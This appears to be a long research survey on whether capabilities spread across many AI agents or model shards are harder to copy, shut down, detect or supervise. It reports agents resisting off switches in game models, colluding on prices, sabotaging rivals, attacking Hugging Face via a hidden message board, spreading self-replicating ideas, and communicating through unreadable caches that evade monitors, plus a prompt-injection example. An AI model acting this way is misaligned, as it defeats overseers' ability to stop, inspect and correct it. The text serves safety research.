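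The guarantee also depends on the chip's manufacturer and on all the software that handles the data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent failures at companies that use trusted hardware to protect customers' prompts. At Phala, attackers got into a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers exploited a flaw in the company's own software to reach a control that should have required a password, then ran malicious code inside the protected machine.

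Neither case involved secret weights, but malicious code that can read prompts inside a protected machine might also be able to read the model. A certificate proves which code is running, but somebody still has to establish that the code is safe, and reviewers can miss flaws. An outside team noticed the missing password at NEAR AI months before the attack but missed the flaws that made it exploitable. Miller also reports that four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed another weakness in a related service.

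### Coalitions and customers

Long and colleagues' method can't stop a coalition that holds every shard at the same time, because shards from the same moment must fit together for the model to work. With eight shards and ten copies of each, a coalition would hold a complete set about 3% of the time if it had 10% of the nodes, and 99% of the time if it had half. Secure computation also fails if enough participants combine their shares. Trusted hardware can resist a coalition of machine owners, but only until they find a way around its protection.

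None of these methods prevents distillation, because the network has to give customers its answers and a participant can also be a customer. If training a student model on those answers costs less than repairing mismatched shards, an attacker has no reason to collect the shards.

Some parts of a split network can reveal more than its answers do. In Pluralis-8B, programs called trainers carried activations from each shard to the next, so anyone with access to a trainer's data could see every shard's inputs and outputs. They could have used those records to train a replacement for each shard separately, rather than learning the whole model from its final answers. Frequent random changes would make such records harder to combine. In the 13-billion-weight model, Pluralis Research had participants send activations directly to one another instead of through trainers.

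## Is a capability spread over many agents harder to shut down or remove?

Splitting a model among many participants makes it harder to copy, but may also make it harder to switch off. The operator of one agent can end its process or cut its power. If a thousand agents run on machines in several countries, stopping one machine leaves the others running, and a court that can give orders to an owner in France may have no power over an owner in Brazil. New agents can also use a shared store to continue the work of agents that were stopped.

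### The no-off problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes an extreme case in which an open network of participants trains and runs a model, with each participant holding a shard and earning a share of the income. A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but this one would keep running as long as the participants still online together held at least one copy of every shard. To stop it, participants would have to give up their income and disconnect at about the same time, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them. A model good enough at influencing people might even attract more machines, and Long argues that it would not need to be self-aware to do so.

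Sabotage might work as an emergency measure. If the network only spot-checks contributors' work, outsiders could spend heavily to join repeatedly and submit bad updates until training failed. Cheap, nearly perfect checking would prevent this, and Long thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only option. Sabotaging the updates also would not affect a model that has finished training.

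Long, whose company Pluralis Research builds such networks, calls this their most significant long-term risk. He still expects them to reduce the overall danger from AI because their training data and methods would be public, no single company would control the model, and nobody could remove its safeguards by retraining a private copy. The last benefit requires that participants can't extract the weights, and Pluralis-8B probably lacked that protection.

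He also expects these networks to become very large if they pay contributors. The 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power, while Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022.

So far, these training runs are much smaller than those behind leading models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run at the time, which produced a model with 72 billion weights from 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 5 × 10^23 operations, 18 times as many as Pluralis-8B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind leading models such as Grok 4, and Covenant-72B is still in that range. The computation used in these runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with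 fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough hardware this decade.

Both projects also had central points of control. A single program, the Authorizer, admitted every node to Pluralis-8B's network. Without new admissions, the network of about 60 contributor nodes would soon have shrunk, since Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures in 40 days. Pluralis could have stopped the run faster by switching off the first and last shards, which it ran itself. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

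Nobody can now withdraw Covenant-72B, because every participant held the whole model and its developers published the weights. Nobody can withdraw any other open-weight model either, even one that a company trained in a single building.

### Removing agents at random and removing hubs

A network can lose most of its members and still contain one large connected group. Suppose links join pairs of agents at random, with an average of c links per agent, and a fraction s of the agents survive. A surviving agent reached through one link has, on average, cs further links to other survivors. If cs is greater than 1, these chains of links keep branching and most of them join into one large group, but if it is less than 1, they die out. With an average of four links per agent, the large group lasts until 75% of the agents have been removed.

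The fraction S of survivors in the large group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−csS).

The table compares this random network with one that has hubs, in which 20 orchestrators are all linked to one another and each of 980 workers is linked to two orchestrators. Both networks have about four links per agent.

| Agents removed at random | Survivors in the largest group, random network | Survivors in the largest group, network with hubs |
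|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 31% | 51% |
| 75% | almost none | 44% |

The network with hubs survives heavy random losses better, because a worker stays connected if either of its orchestrators remains. But removing the 20 orchestrators, or 2% of the agents, isolates every worker. Removing the 20 best-connected agents from the random network would reduce the average number of links only from 4 to about 3.7. Albert, Jeong and Barabási described this contrast in *Nature* in 2000, using maps of the internet and the World Wide Web.

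These calculations assume that nobody repairs the network. OpenAI's package repository was an extreme hub, yet the agents had a new message board two days after OpenAI replaced the repository. The calculations also measure only whether agents can reach one another. Cutting the links between agents achieves little if each can do the job alone, and if the job needs a specialist, losing that one agent can stop it even though the other agents are still connected.

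### The GameOver Zeus takedown

Criminals have been building networks without a centre for years. GameOver Zeus was a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled remotely, and was used mainly to steal banking passwords. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and a million machines. Each machine kept a list of others and exchanged data and updates with them, so the authorities could not shut the botnet down just by seizing a central server.

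In May 2014, the FBI, police forces in other countries and several security companies attacked the way the machines found one another. They fed the machines false addresses until they communicated only with a server the authorities controlled, and blocked the web domains the software used as a fallback. In July, the US Justice Department said the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active machines, although the number infected had fallen by only 31%. That month, security researchers found a new version of the software that no longer used the peer-to-peer design.

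The operation shows that a network with no central server can be stopped without cleaning every machine in it. But it took international cooperation, and it worked because infected machines accepted false addresses. Language-model agents might be harder to fool if they sign their messages, as some agents on OpenAI's board did.

### What the agents depend on

In another respect, agents are easier to stop than a botnet, whose software runs on ordinary computers. An agent on Claude or GPT has to send every step of its work to a data centre, and the company that provides the model can refuse those requests. When OpenAI withdrew its research model after the attack on Hugging Face, no agent could use that model, however many copies of the agents' notes existed. Switching off one model may therefore be enough to stop a network of a thousand agents.

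This concentration also helps governments. Epoch AI argues that they can regulate leading models fairly easily while only a handful of companies can afford to train them, but that training over the internet limits the reach of such regulation.

The provider has to know which customers' agents to cut off, though, and withdrawing a model also affects its honest users. A network can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, which would probably be less capable but couldn't be turned off by any provider. The knowledge can also outlast the model, as when agents on a different OpenAI model used what earlier agents had left in the repository.

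### Harder to copy, easier to stop

Suppose a system has n parts and works with any k of them. Copying it requires k parts, and stopping it requires removing n − k + 1, so that fewer than k remain. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, making the system harder to copy also makes it easier to stop.

| Parts needed, out of 11 | Parts needed to copy | Parts to remove to stop it |
|---|---|---|
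| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 |

General knowledge in a network of agents that run on identical weights belongs in the first row, and a model split into shards, with only one copy of each, belongs in the last.

With eight shards and ten copies of each, a copier still needs only eight nodes, one for each shard, but someone trying to stop the model has to remove all ten copies of any one shard. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each node, independently of the others.

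| Copies of each of eight shards | Chance of holding every shard | Chance of holding all copies of some shard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 57% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 3% | about 1 in a billion |

Adding replicas lowers the chance that someone can stop the model but raises the chance that someone can copy it.

With more nodes, a designer can make a system harder both to copy and to stop. If the smallest group that can run a system of N nodes has a members, removing any N − a + 1 nodes stops it, because too few are left. The smallest number of nodes needed to copy the system and the smallest number that must be removed to stop it therefore add up to at most N + 1. The 80 nodes in this example allow a total of 81, but eight shards with ten copies each reach only 18, because copying takes 8 nodes and stopping takes 10. If the system instead needed any 40 of 80 parts, a copier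 would have to obtain 40 and someone stopping it would have to remove 41. Secret sharing can achieve this for a key, but it is very slow for a working model.

Someone stopping the network has to remove every copy of a shard before replacements arrive, whereas someone copying it can collect shards gradually unless the network keeps changing them. Even after a shutdown, a student model trained on the network's answers would keep running.

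### Would the agents accept being switched off?

The number of agents matters less if they accept human decisions to stop them, a property called corrigibility. In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. If the agent is unsure whether its action would be good and trusts the person's judgement, waiting is its best choice because the person will block the action if it is harmful.

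Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that two agents that would each wait when alone may refuse to wait together. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can cancel either. An agent can launch its campaign and override the manager, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. The manager knows what each campaign is really worth but sometimes makes mistakes. Offered a campaign worth u or nothing, the manager approves it with probability

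e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. In the example β is 1, so the manager approves a campaign worth 1 about 73% of the time.

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, both with a variance of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value agent 1 expects for the firm, and the second is the value agent 2 expects.

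| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (expected value 0.49) to acting (0.48), and agent 2 likewise prefers waiting if agent 1 is off. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then prefers acting (0.10) to waiting (0.03). When both are acting, neither gains by changing its choice, and this is the only stable combination in which neither agent chooses at random. Both agents have a lower expected value than if they had both waited.

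This happens because an agent's decision has less at stake when the other campaign is already running. On its own, an agent waits if the expected value of its action is within σ²/(2β) of zero, where σ² is the variance. Here that limit is 0.5, just above the expected value of 0.48. If agent 2 has already launched, agent 1's campaign adds 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, with an expected value of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit falls to 0.16, which is below 0.384, so agent 1 no longer waits. Waiting would risk the manager choosing to run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

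The example depends on the manager making mistakes. If agents were sure that the manager always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than acting, because the manager could pick whatever acting would have produced. The example also starts close to the limit, since each agent alone prefers waiting by only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values. They prove that it can't happen when the joint value is the sum, however many agents there are.

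The model has one human overseer and, in most of the analysis, two agents. The agents want what is best for the human and can override the off switch. They choose at the same time, can't communicate, have fixed beliefs and know each other's beliefs. Letting them communicate could help in some cases. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, two nations' cyber-defence systems each get a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, so the agents only need to reassure each other that they will wait. But in the advertising example, agent 1 would still gain by breaking a promise to wait.

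The earlier *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies a two-player game in which agents can always ask a person for supervision. Both works are mathematical, and neither includes tests on language-model agents. A provider that can cut off its model doesn't need the agents' consent, so the result matters most for agents that can keep themselves running.

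### Does removed knowledge come back?

When a secret is split into shares, the agents can rebuild a deleted share as long as at least k others remain. In the earlier example, the shares were 16, 4 and 9. If someone deletes the third, the first two agents can work out the line 11 + 5x, calculate its value at x = 3, which is 9 modulo 17, and give that share to a replacement agent.

Ordinary knowledge can return in more ways. After its context is wiped, an agent may read the same fact again in a shared store or receive it from another agent. Wiping the context also doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

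In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve the messages, keeping the versions that spread best. In one experiment, agents met in pairs for ten turns, after which the researchers wiped the agents' contexts and left only their files. To keep spreading, an idea had to get into the new agent's files and make that agent pass it on at its next meeting. The researchers did not test whether an idea came back after an infected network was cleaned, but a cleaned agent would be in much the same position as the new agents in the experiment.

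The idea spread more often when an agent stored it in its SOUL.md file, which its software inserted into the model's instructions at every start. Agents with the idea in that file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it elsewhere, because agents in the second group often overlooked the idea or didn't mention it. For an operator who wants to remove an idea, the files that load automatically are therefore a sensible place to check first.

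A partial clean-up might not last. Suppose 100 agents in a large network have the idea, and an operator resets 90 of them. If each of the remaining ten meets four clean agents in every round and infects 55% of them, 32 agents will be infected after one round and about 102 after two. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that an operator may have to reset most infected agents at once to stop an idea from taking over the network again.

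The researchers nevertheless consider the present danger limited. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to write messages that would get past it. Agents with the warning often persuaded the infected agent to delete the idea from its file, so the cure could spread too. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every instruction the researchers tried to spread between pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never passed on a harmful ideology, though both models spread some ideas in other settings or forms. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to instructions to take a particular action, so more capable models are not always safer. On a copy of a social network for agents, the method worked only when a conventional computer virus carried out part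 of it.

The ideas also changed as they spread. After several meetings, a message about the rights of AI systems became a general promise to treat other minds as real. An operator who searches for the original wording could miss the later version. Messages that included instructions to copy them word for word changed less, but would be easier to find.

Anderson notes that these results might partly reflect how hard it is to invent ideas that would spread in a real network. He also argues that shutting down groups of agents will tend to leave the most persistent ones. His example is the return of OpenAI's message board, but agents had also learned to make such boards in training, so its return is weak evidence that shutdowns select for persistence.

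Removal would be harder if messages never mentioned the idea they carried. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether an idea can spread this way, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that associates certain three-digit numbers with particular animals. They told the first of six agents to love a number. Being told to love 613, for example, made the agent more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The first agent talked to the second about the number, the second talked to the third, and so on. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

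The effect faded along the chain but did not disappear. With the strongest number, the sixth agent named the lion 9.4 times as often as the model normally did. Part of that increase came from talking about numbers at all, and the agent named the lion 6.3 times as often as it did with random numbers. For seven of the ten animals tested, the difference from random numbers was no longer statistically significant by the sixth agent.

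The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers chosen to make the model more truthful with numbers chosen to make it less so. On 684 questions about common misconceptions, the third agent averaged 74.2% with the first set and 73.8% with the second, a difference of about three questions.

A filter that searches for mentions of lions would find nothing to delete in these conversations. But the agents discussed the number openly, so a monitor could still notice their unusual enthusiasm for 613 without knowing its effect. The link between the number and the animal is also specific to the model. An agent with different weights might repeat the number without acquiring the preference, so it may be easier to remove the preference from a network that runs on several models than from one whose agents all use the same model.

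## Is a capability spread over many agents harder to detect, test and supervise?

People must notice a problem in a network before they will switch it off or remove an idea from it. The developer of a single model can test it before release and watch what it does afterwards. A network can be dangerous even if each of its agents passes those tests. But the agents exchange messages that an inspector may be able to read, and some researchers think this makes networks easier to supervise than one very capable model.

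### General intelligence in pieces

Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that it might first appear in a network of narrower agents that have different skills and pass work to one another. They call this patchwork AGI.

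In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator assembles a financial report. None of the four can produce the report alone, so testing each agent separately would not reveal that they can produce it together. This may not be a joint capability in the strict sense, because one agent with all the tools might do just as well. That distinction matters less to an inspector, who has to judge the agents with the tools they have.

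Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly because a leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that routes work among them. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single general system may well arrive before such a network. The argument about testing would still apply to any network that can do more than its members.

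Developers can test a new model before they release it. But a network may gain an ability when someone connects existing agents to a better orchestrator, or when agents discover one another's skills without an orchestrator. Neither change involves releasing a new model, so nothing prompts a new test.

A large network has too many possible groups of agents to test them all in advance. A thousand agents, for example, can form about 166 million groups of three. If the agents come in only ten kinds, there are 220 combinations of three to test, but testing these is enough only if agents of the same kind behave alike regardless of what is in their contexts.

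Tomašev and colleagues would therefore monitor the network while it runs. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information. This might have identified the most active coordinators on OpenAI's message board, if the people responsible had known about the board.

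### A market with circuit breakers

The same researchers propose that agents trade services in a controlled market and reach the outside world only through monitored gateways. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. A log would record the agents' decisions. Each entry would include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changes to old entries could be detected.

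Fees and bonds would discourage harmful behaviour. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the extra text makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent taking on risky work would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

Circuit breakers, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading in a crash, would respond to sudden changes. If transactions between agents surged, or one group used an unusual share of the computing power, the market would raise fees or limit requests. In a more serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until overseers had worked out what was happening.

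Tomašev and colleagues admit that much of this still needs to be developed. They propose keeping the circuit breakers' thresholds secret and changing them, because agents might learn to stay just below them. People who approve important actions could receive more requests than they can check. A dangerous network could escape through the same gateways that make the market useful, and anyone who took over the market's infrastructure could turn off its protections.

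The proposal also assumes that agents use the channels their overseers provide. OpenAI's agents improvised their own message board, and a log of official transactions would not have included it.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that many safety properties of individual agents don't carry over to groups. Agents that would each accept being switched off may resist when they act together, as in the multi-agent off-switch game. People can also split harmful work into parts that each look harmless.

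Franco and Gershenson (2026) formalize this argument in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They call an agent unsafe if it ever tells its computer to run a program that behaves like a known dangerous one, and they conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might write programs but never run them, while another runs whatever it finds in a shared folder. Alone, the second agent has nothing to run, but if the first puts a dangerous program in the folder, the second will run it.

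Their other results apply to single agents too. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, an inspector has to know whether the harmless program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible in principle, but it is still impractical in the worst case. So using a single agent doesn't guarantee that a complete safety check is possible, and the theorem about groups doesn't show how often they go wrong in practice.

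In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same tasks to groups of agents and to a single agent running the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, all based on cases brought by US regulators, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose goals were easiest to reach by harmful means. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns discussed the request by email. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing.

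Groups of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that scored higher for business value than a single agent's, but much lower for ethics. A language model graded the ethics using principles that Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, publishes for Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher. The single agent also refused more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but the difference was still 2.27 points when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also scored the single agent's higher, with an average of 0.72 out of 1 compared with 0.38 for the groups'.

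The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their work without considering whether the whole plan was ethical. Some agents with a broader view objected by email, but other agents ignored them and then stopped writing to them. As with the private facts in hidden-profile tasks, the right information was present in the group but didn't change the outcome.

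The other two tasks involved writing software. In one, agents built a news recommender, and false stories tended to attract more views. Single agents usually combined a language model with fixed rules against misinformation, while groups usually left out such rules. In one group, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced version but approved the request without mentioning that the two versions conflicted.

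The other software task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. The ethics score depended on how many cases the program missed. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much lower groups scored on ethics than single agents in all three kinds of task.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
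| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between groups and single agents on two kinds of task. On the third, groups and single agents improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed little or no gap on most tasks, though GPT-4.1's ethics scores were low for both groups and single agents, and GPT-5-mini agents had trouble sending emails in the right format. These models are all old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current networks. How the gap varies across models and tasks is more informative, because an inspector who had tested only single agents could not have predicted which groups would do worse.

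Developers rarely run such tests. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in their published safety reports: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena.

### The case for limited agents

Tomašev and colleagues also think a network could be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because regulating transactions between agents may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning inside one model. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues base their proposal on this idea in the 2026 position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They want developers to build capable systems out of agents with deliberately limited abilities, data and permissions.

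One of their examples is an office assistant that can read private files, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders. If a single agent can do all three, a malicious web page could instruct it to send the files to an attacker. A safer design would give these powers to separate agents and restrict what they can send one another. If the agent that browses the web can return only a date and a price, it cannot pass on the malicious instruction. Separating the powers would achieve much less if the agents could forward any text.

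An inspector can check a limited agent against a short list of what it may read, which tools it may use and what it may send. The connections between agents are also places to record, block or verify what they do. Hyland and colleagues suggest separating planning from carrying out the plan, and proposing an action from approving it, so that a harmful action has to get past several agents. They accept that this gives less general capability for the same computing power, and don't claim it suits every task.

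Shen and colleagues' results are a problem for this proposal, because the agents that ignored ethics were the ones with narrow jobs. A designer could write the relevant constraints into every job, or let an agent with a broad view block the final result, which the objectors in the consultancy could not do. Adding reviewers alone may not be enough, since Shen and colleagues found that basic forms of review did not close the gap.

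Hyland and colleagues warn that the orchestrator could become the new single powerful system. If it can access all the information and tools and is capable enough to direct the other agents, limiting those agents achieves little. They suggest using several orchestrators that have narrow duties and check one another, setting clear rules for assigning tasks, and leaving high-stakes decisions to humans.

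However, limiting an orchestrator can make it less effective. The orchestrator in Yang and Shi's customer-service team often gave unusable instructions because it had too little information about another agent's tools. It is also unclear how reliably developers can limit an agent's abilities. Hyland and colleagues list open questions, such as whether an agent with restricted planning would compensate in some other way, and note that several limited abilities may be dangerous in combination.

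### Would the agents collude?

Separate agents can check one another only if they don't conspire. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued since 2019 that people could get useful answers from untrusted superintelligent systems by using many specialised ones, with some proposing answers and others looking for errors or deception.

Drexler thinks designers can make collusion very difficult. It is easiest among a few similar agents that talk freely, face the same situation repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder if the agents have different training and opposing tasks, communicate through a few controlled channels, and make one-off decisions without knowing who else is involved. It is harder still if a single agent can foil the plot by exposing it. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so examples of agents that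 do collude don't refute him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, replies that people should not expect to trick twenty far more intelligent systems into betraying one another if all of them could do better by cooperating. Even systems that want different futures might prefer to take control together and divide the gains rather than let people switch them off. They might also predict one another's decisions well enough to cooperate without communicating, while people would be unable to predict those decisions.

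Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might not cooperate, but asks how they would protect anyone from the stronger ones that soon follow. Drexler proposes using the weaker systems to plan and build defences before the stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky would still prefer one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem to a group of systems that monitor one another, because the group would have to be good at reasoning about minds and deception.

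Experiments with current models give each position some support. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list, so removing direct communication was not enough to stop the price matching. However, the agents were similar, played repeatedly and could see every price, all conditions Drexler would avoid.

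In another of Anthropic's tests, three agents on the same model had to convert one program into three programming languages. Although they shared a model, they sabotaged one another by locking accounts and writing programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. But among agents running Claude Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce 98% of the time. This fits Yudkowsky's view that capable agents find ways to cooperate even when their instructions conflict. However, these agents weren't conspiring against people, and those that made truces often asked for a person to step in.

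The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying for anyone who relies on defectors. In August 2026, Anderson knew of no evidence that any of the roughly 700 attacking agents had tried to report or stop it. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it was less than 0.1%. Anderson points out that the agents weren't a random sample, because they probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Nearly all of them also ran on the same model, and nobody had assigned any of them to watch the others.

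These tests can't show what systems far more intelligent than people would do. For current agents, they suggest that designers should use different models and assign some agents to find fault, rather than expect instances of the same model to expose each other.

### Can an inspector read the messages?

Hyland and colleagues concede that a network may be harder to predict than one model. But they think it can be easier to govern if the agents use only readable channels, because inspectors can read messages more easily than the numbers inside a model. Even text may not be readable, because agents may write in abbreviations that outsiders struggle to follow, as many did on OpenAI's message board.

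Training could make networks of agents even harder to supervise. Anderson warns that training agents to work together within a limited number of tokens or turns rewards short messages, which may be harder for people to follow. If developers also penalise agents whenever another model detects bad behaviour in their messages, the agents may learn to hide it.

Some agents can now communicate without text. As a Transformer processes text, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and uses them to process later tokens. These keys and values make up the key-value cache. Agents normally send each other text, which the receiver has to process from the beginning. If the sender passes on its cache instead, the receiver can continue as though it had read everything in the sender's context.

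*Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys 18 main methods of this kind. The simplest require agents with matching models, and all the agents in the *Agent Primitives* (2026) experiments run the same model. For *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), Rossi, Raghunath and Wu trained a small adapter that translates one model's cache for another, and in early experiments it was 8.5 times faster than text. According to *KVMARK* (2026), agents that exchange caches also do better than those that exchange text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming. Developers therefore have practical reasons to let agents communicate in a form that people can't read.

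The cache is also much larger than the text. In Llama 3.2 1B, it contains 16,384 numbers per token, so a 1,000-token message grows from about 4 kilobytes of text to 33 megabytes at 16-bit precision. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) shrinks the message by sending the numbers from only one layer, but this doesn't make it easier to read.

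If a cache was made from text, the operator can save that text for inspectors. But with a method called LatentMAS, agents also reason without producing words and include the results in the cache, so no full written version exists. An inspector with the same model could load the cache into a new copy and ask that copy what the cache means, but would have to trust its answer.

Most research on these methods aims at better or more efficient cooperation. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) instead studies malicious agents, and *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to reveal whether someone has altered a cache in transit, though an inspector still wouldn't know what the cache meant. Other researchers have combined caches with text to keep more control. An inspector's best protection may be a rule that agents must communicate in plain text, even if that makes them slower.

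An inspector can sometimes check the result without reading the agents' messages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer can check every step of such a proof, however the agents found it, but few other tasks have answers that are so easy to check. Checking the proof would not reveal whether an agent had exceeded its permissions, and the team also worked under several layers of safety controls.

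### Do the agents fail independently?

Suppose five agents review every plan, and each misses 20% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss only about 0.03% of harmful plans. But if they share a weakness that makes them all miss the same 5% of harmful plans, at least 5% will get through, even if the operator adds more reviewers with that weakness.

Both sides depend on this independence. Tomašev and colleagues' layers of defence work well only if they mostly fail independently of one another. Hyland and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote among many voters is almost always right if they judge independently and each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. They warn that agents can lose this advantage if they share training data or tools, or imitate one another.

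Agents that share the same weights are especially likely to make the same mistake. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. A single agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but together they made the system almost useless.

Anderson thinks safety researchers underestimate the risk from a model that behaves badly only in certain situations, though they often worry about one that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. The first kind can also cause a disaster if thousands of its instances enter such a situation together. For example, all the agents at a company might read the same code repository, and one file in it could affect them all. He recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different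 model families. This reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, because different developers may still use similar data and methods.

Similarity does help with testing. If a thousand agents respond the same way, a fault found in one will probably exist in the rest, and the developer can correct the shared weights. An operator may therefore want most agents to be alike and the reviewers to be different.

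### Can anyone trace who was responsible?

A harmful decision that passes through many agents may have no single cause. In Shen and colleagues' news task, the operator asked for more views, a manager divided the work, one agent proposed the strategy, and another approved it. An inspector who read every message would still have to decide how much each party contributed.

Hyland and colleagues suggest finding the parts responsible for a harm by changing one part and seeing whether the harm still occurs. This works well if one agent caused it. But suppose two agents both tell a third that a false payment is approved, and either message is enough to make the third agent pay. Removing just one of the two wouldn't stop the payment, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible.

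Inspectors also need to know who did what. In the fight over programming languages, some agents disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Cryptographic signatures make this harder, and a tamper-proof log preserves the order of events. However, a signature shows only which key was used, not whether another agent deceived the signer. Privacy can also be an obstacle if different owners refuse to share their agents' records.

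Victims may not need to establish each agent's part in the harm. Under corporate law, a firm can be liable without anyone working out each employee's share, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar rules for groups of agents. Such rules are fairly simple to apply when one company runs the whole network, but harder when agents from several companies interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a framework for that situation, prepared for the Australian government. Hyland and colleagues list liability for harm caused by interactions between agents as an unsolved problem.

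### What an inspector gains and loses from distillation

An owner could avoid some of these problems by training a single model to replace the network. An inspector would then have one set of weights to test, with no combinations of agents. They could ask the model the same question many times from the same starting point, whereas a running network changes as its agents write to their files and shared stores. There would be no separate agents to collude, and the model would clearly have one operator.

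But with the student, the operator would have no messages between agents to read and no boundaries between agents at which to block a step. The student might write out its reasoning, but it could reach answers by a different method from the network's, in which case the network's old messages wouldn't explain its decisions. If the student also received all the agents' permissions, a single mistake could do more damage.

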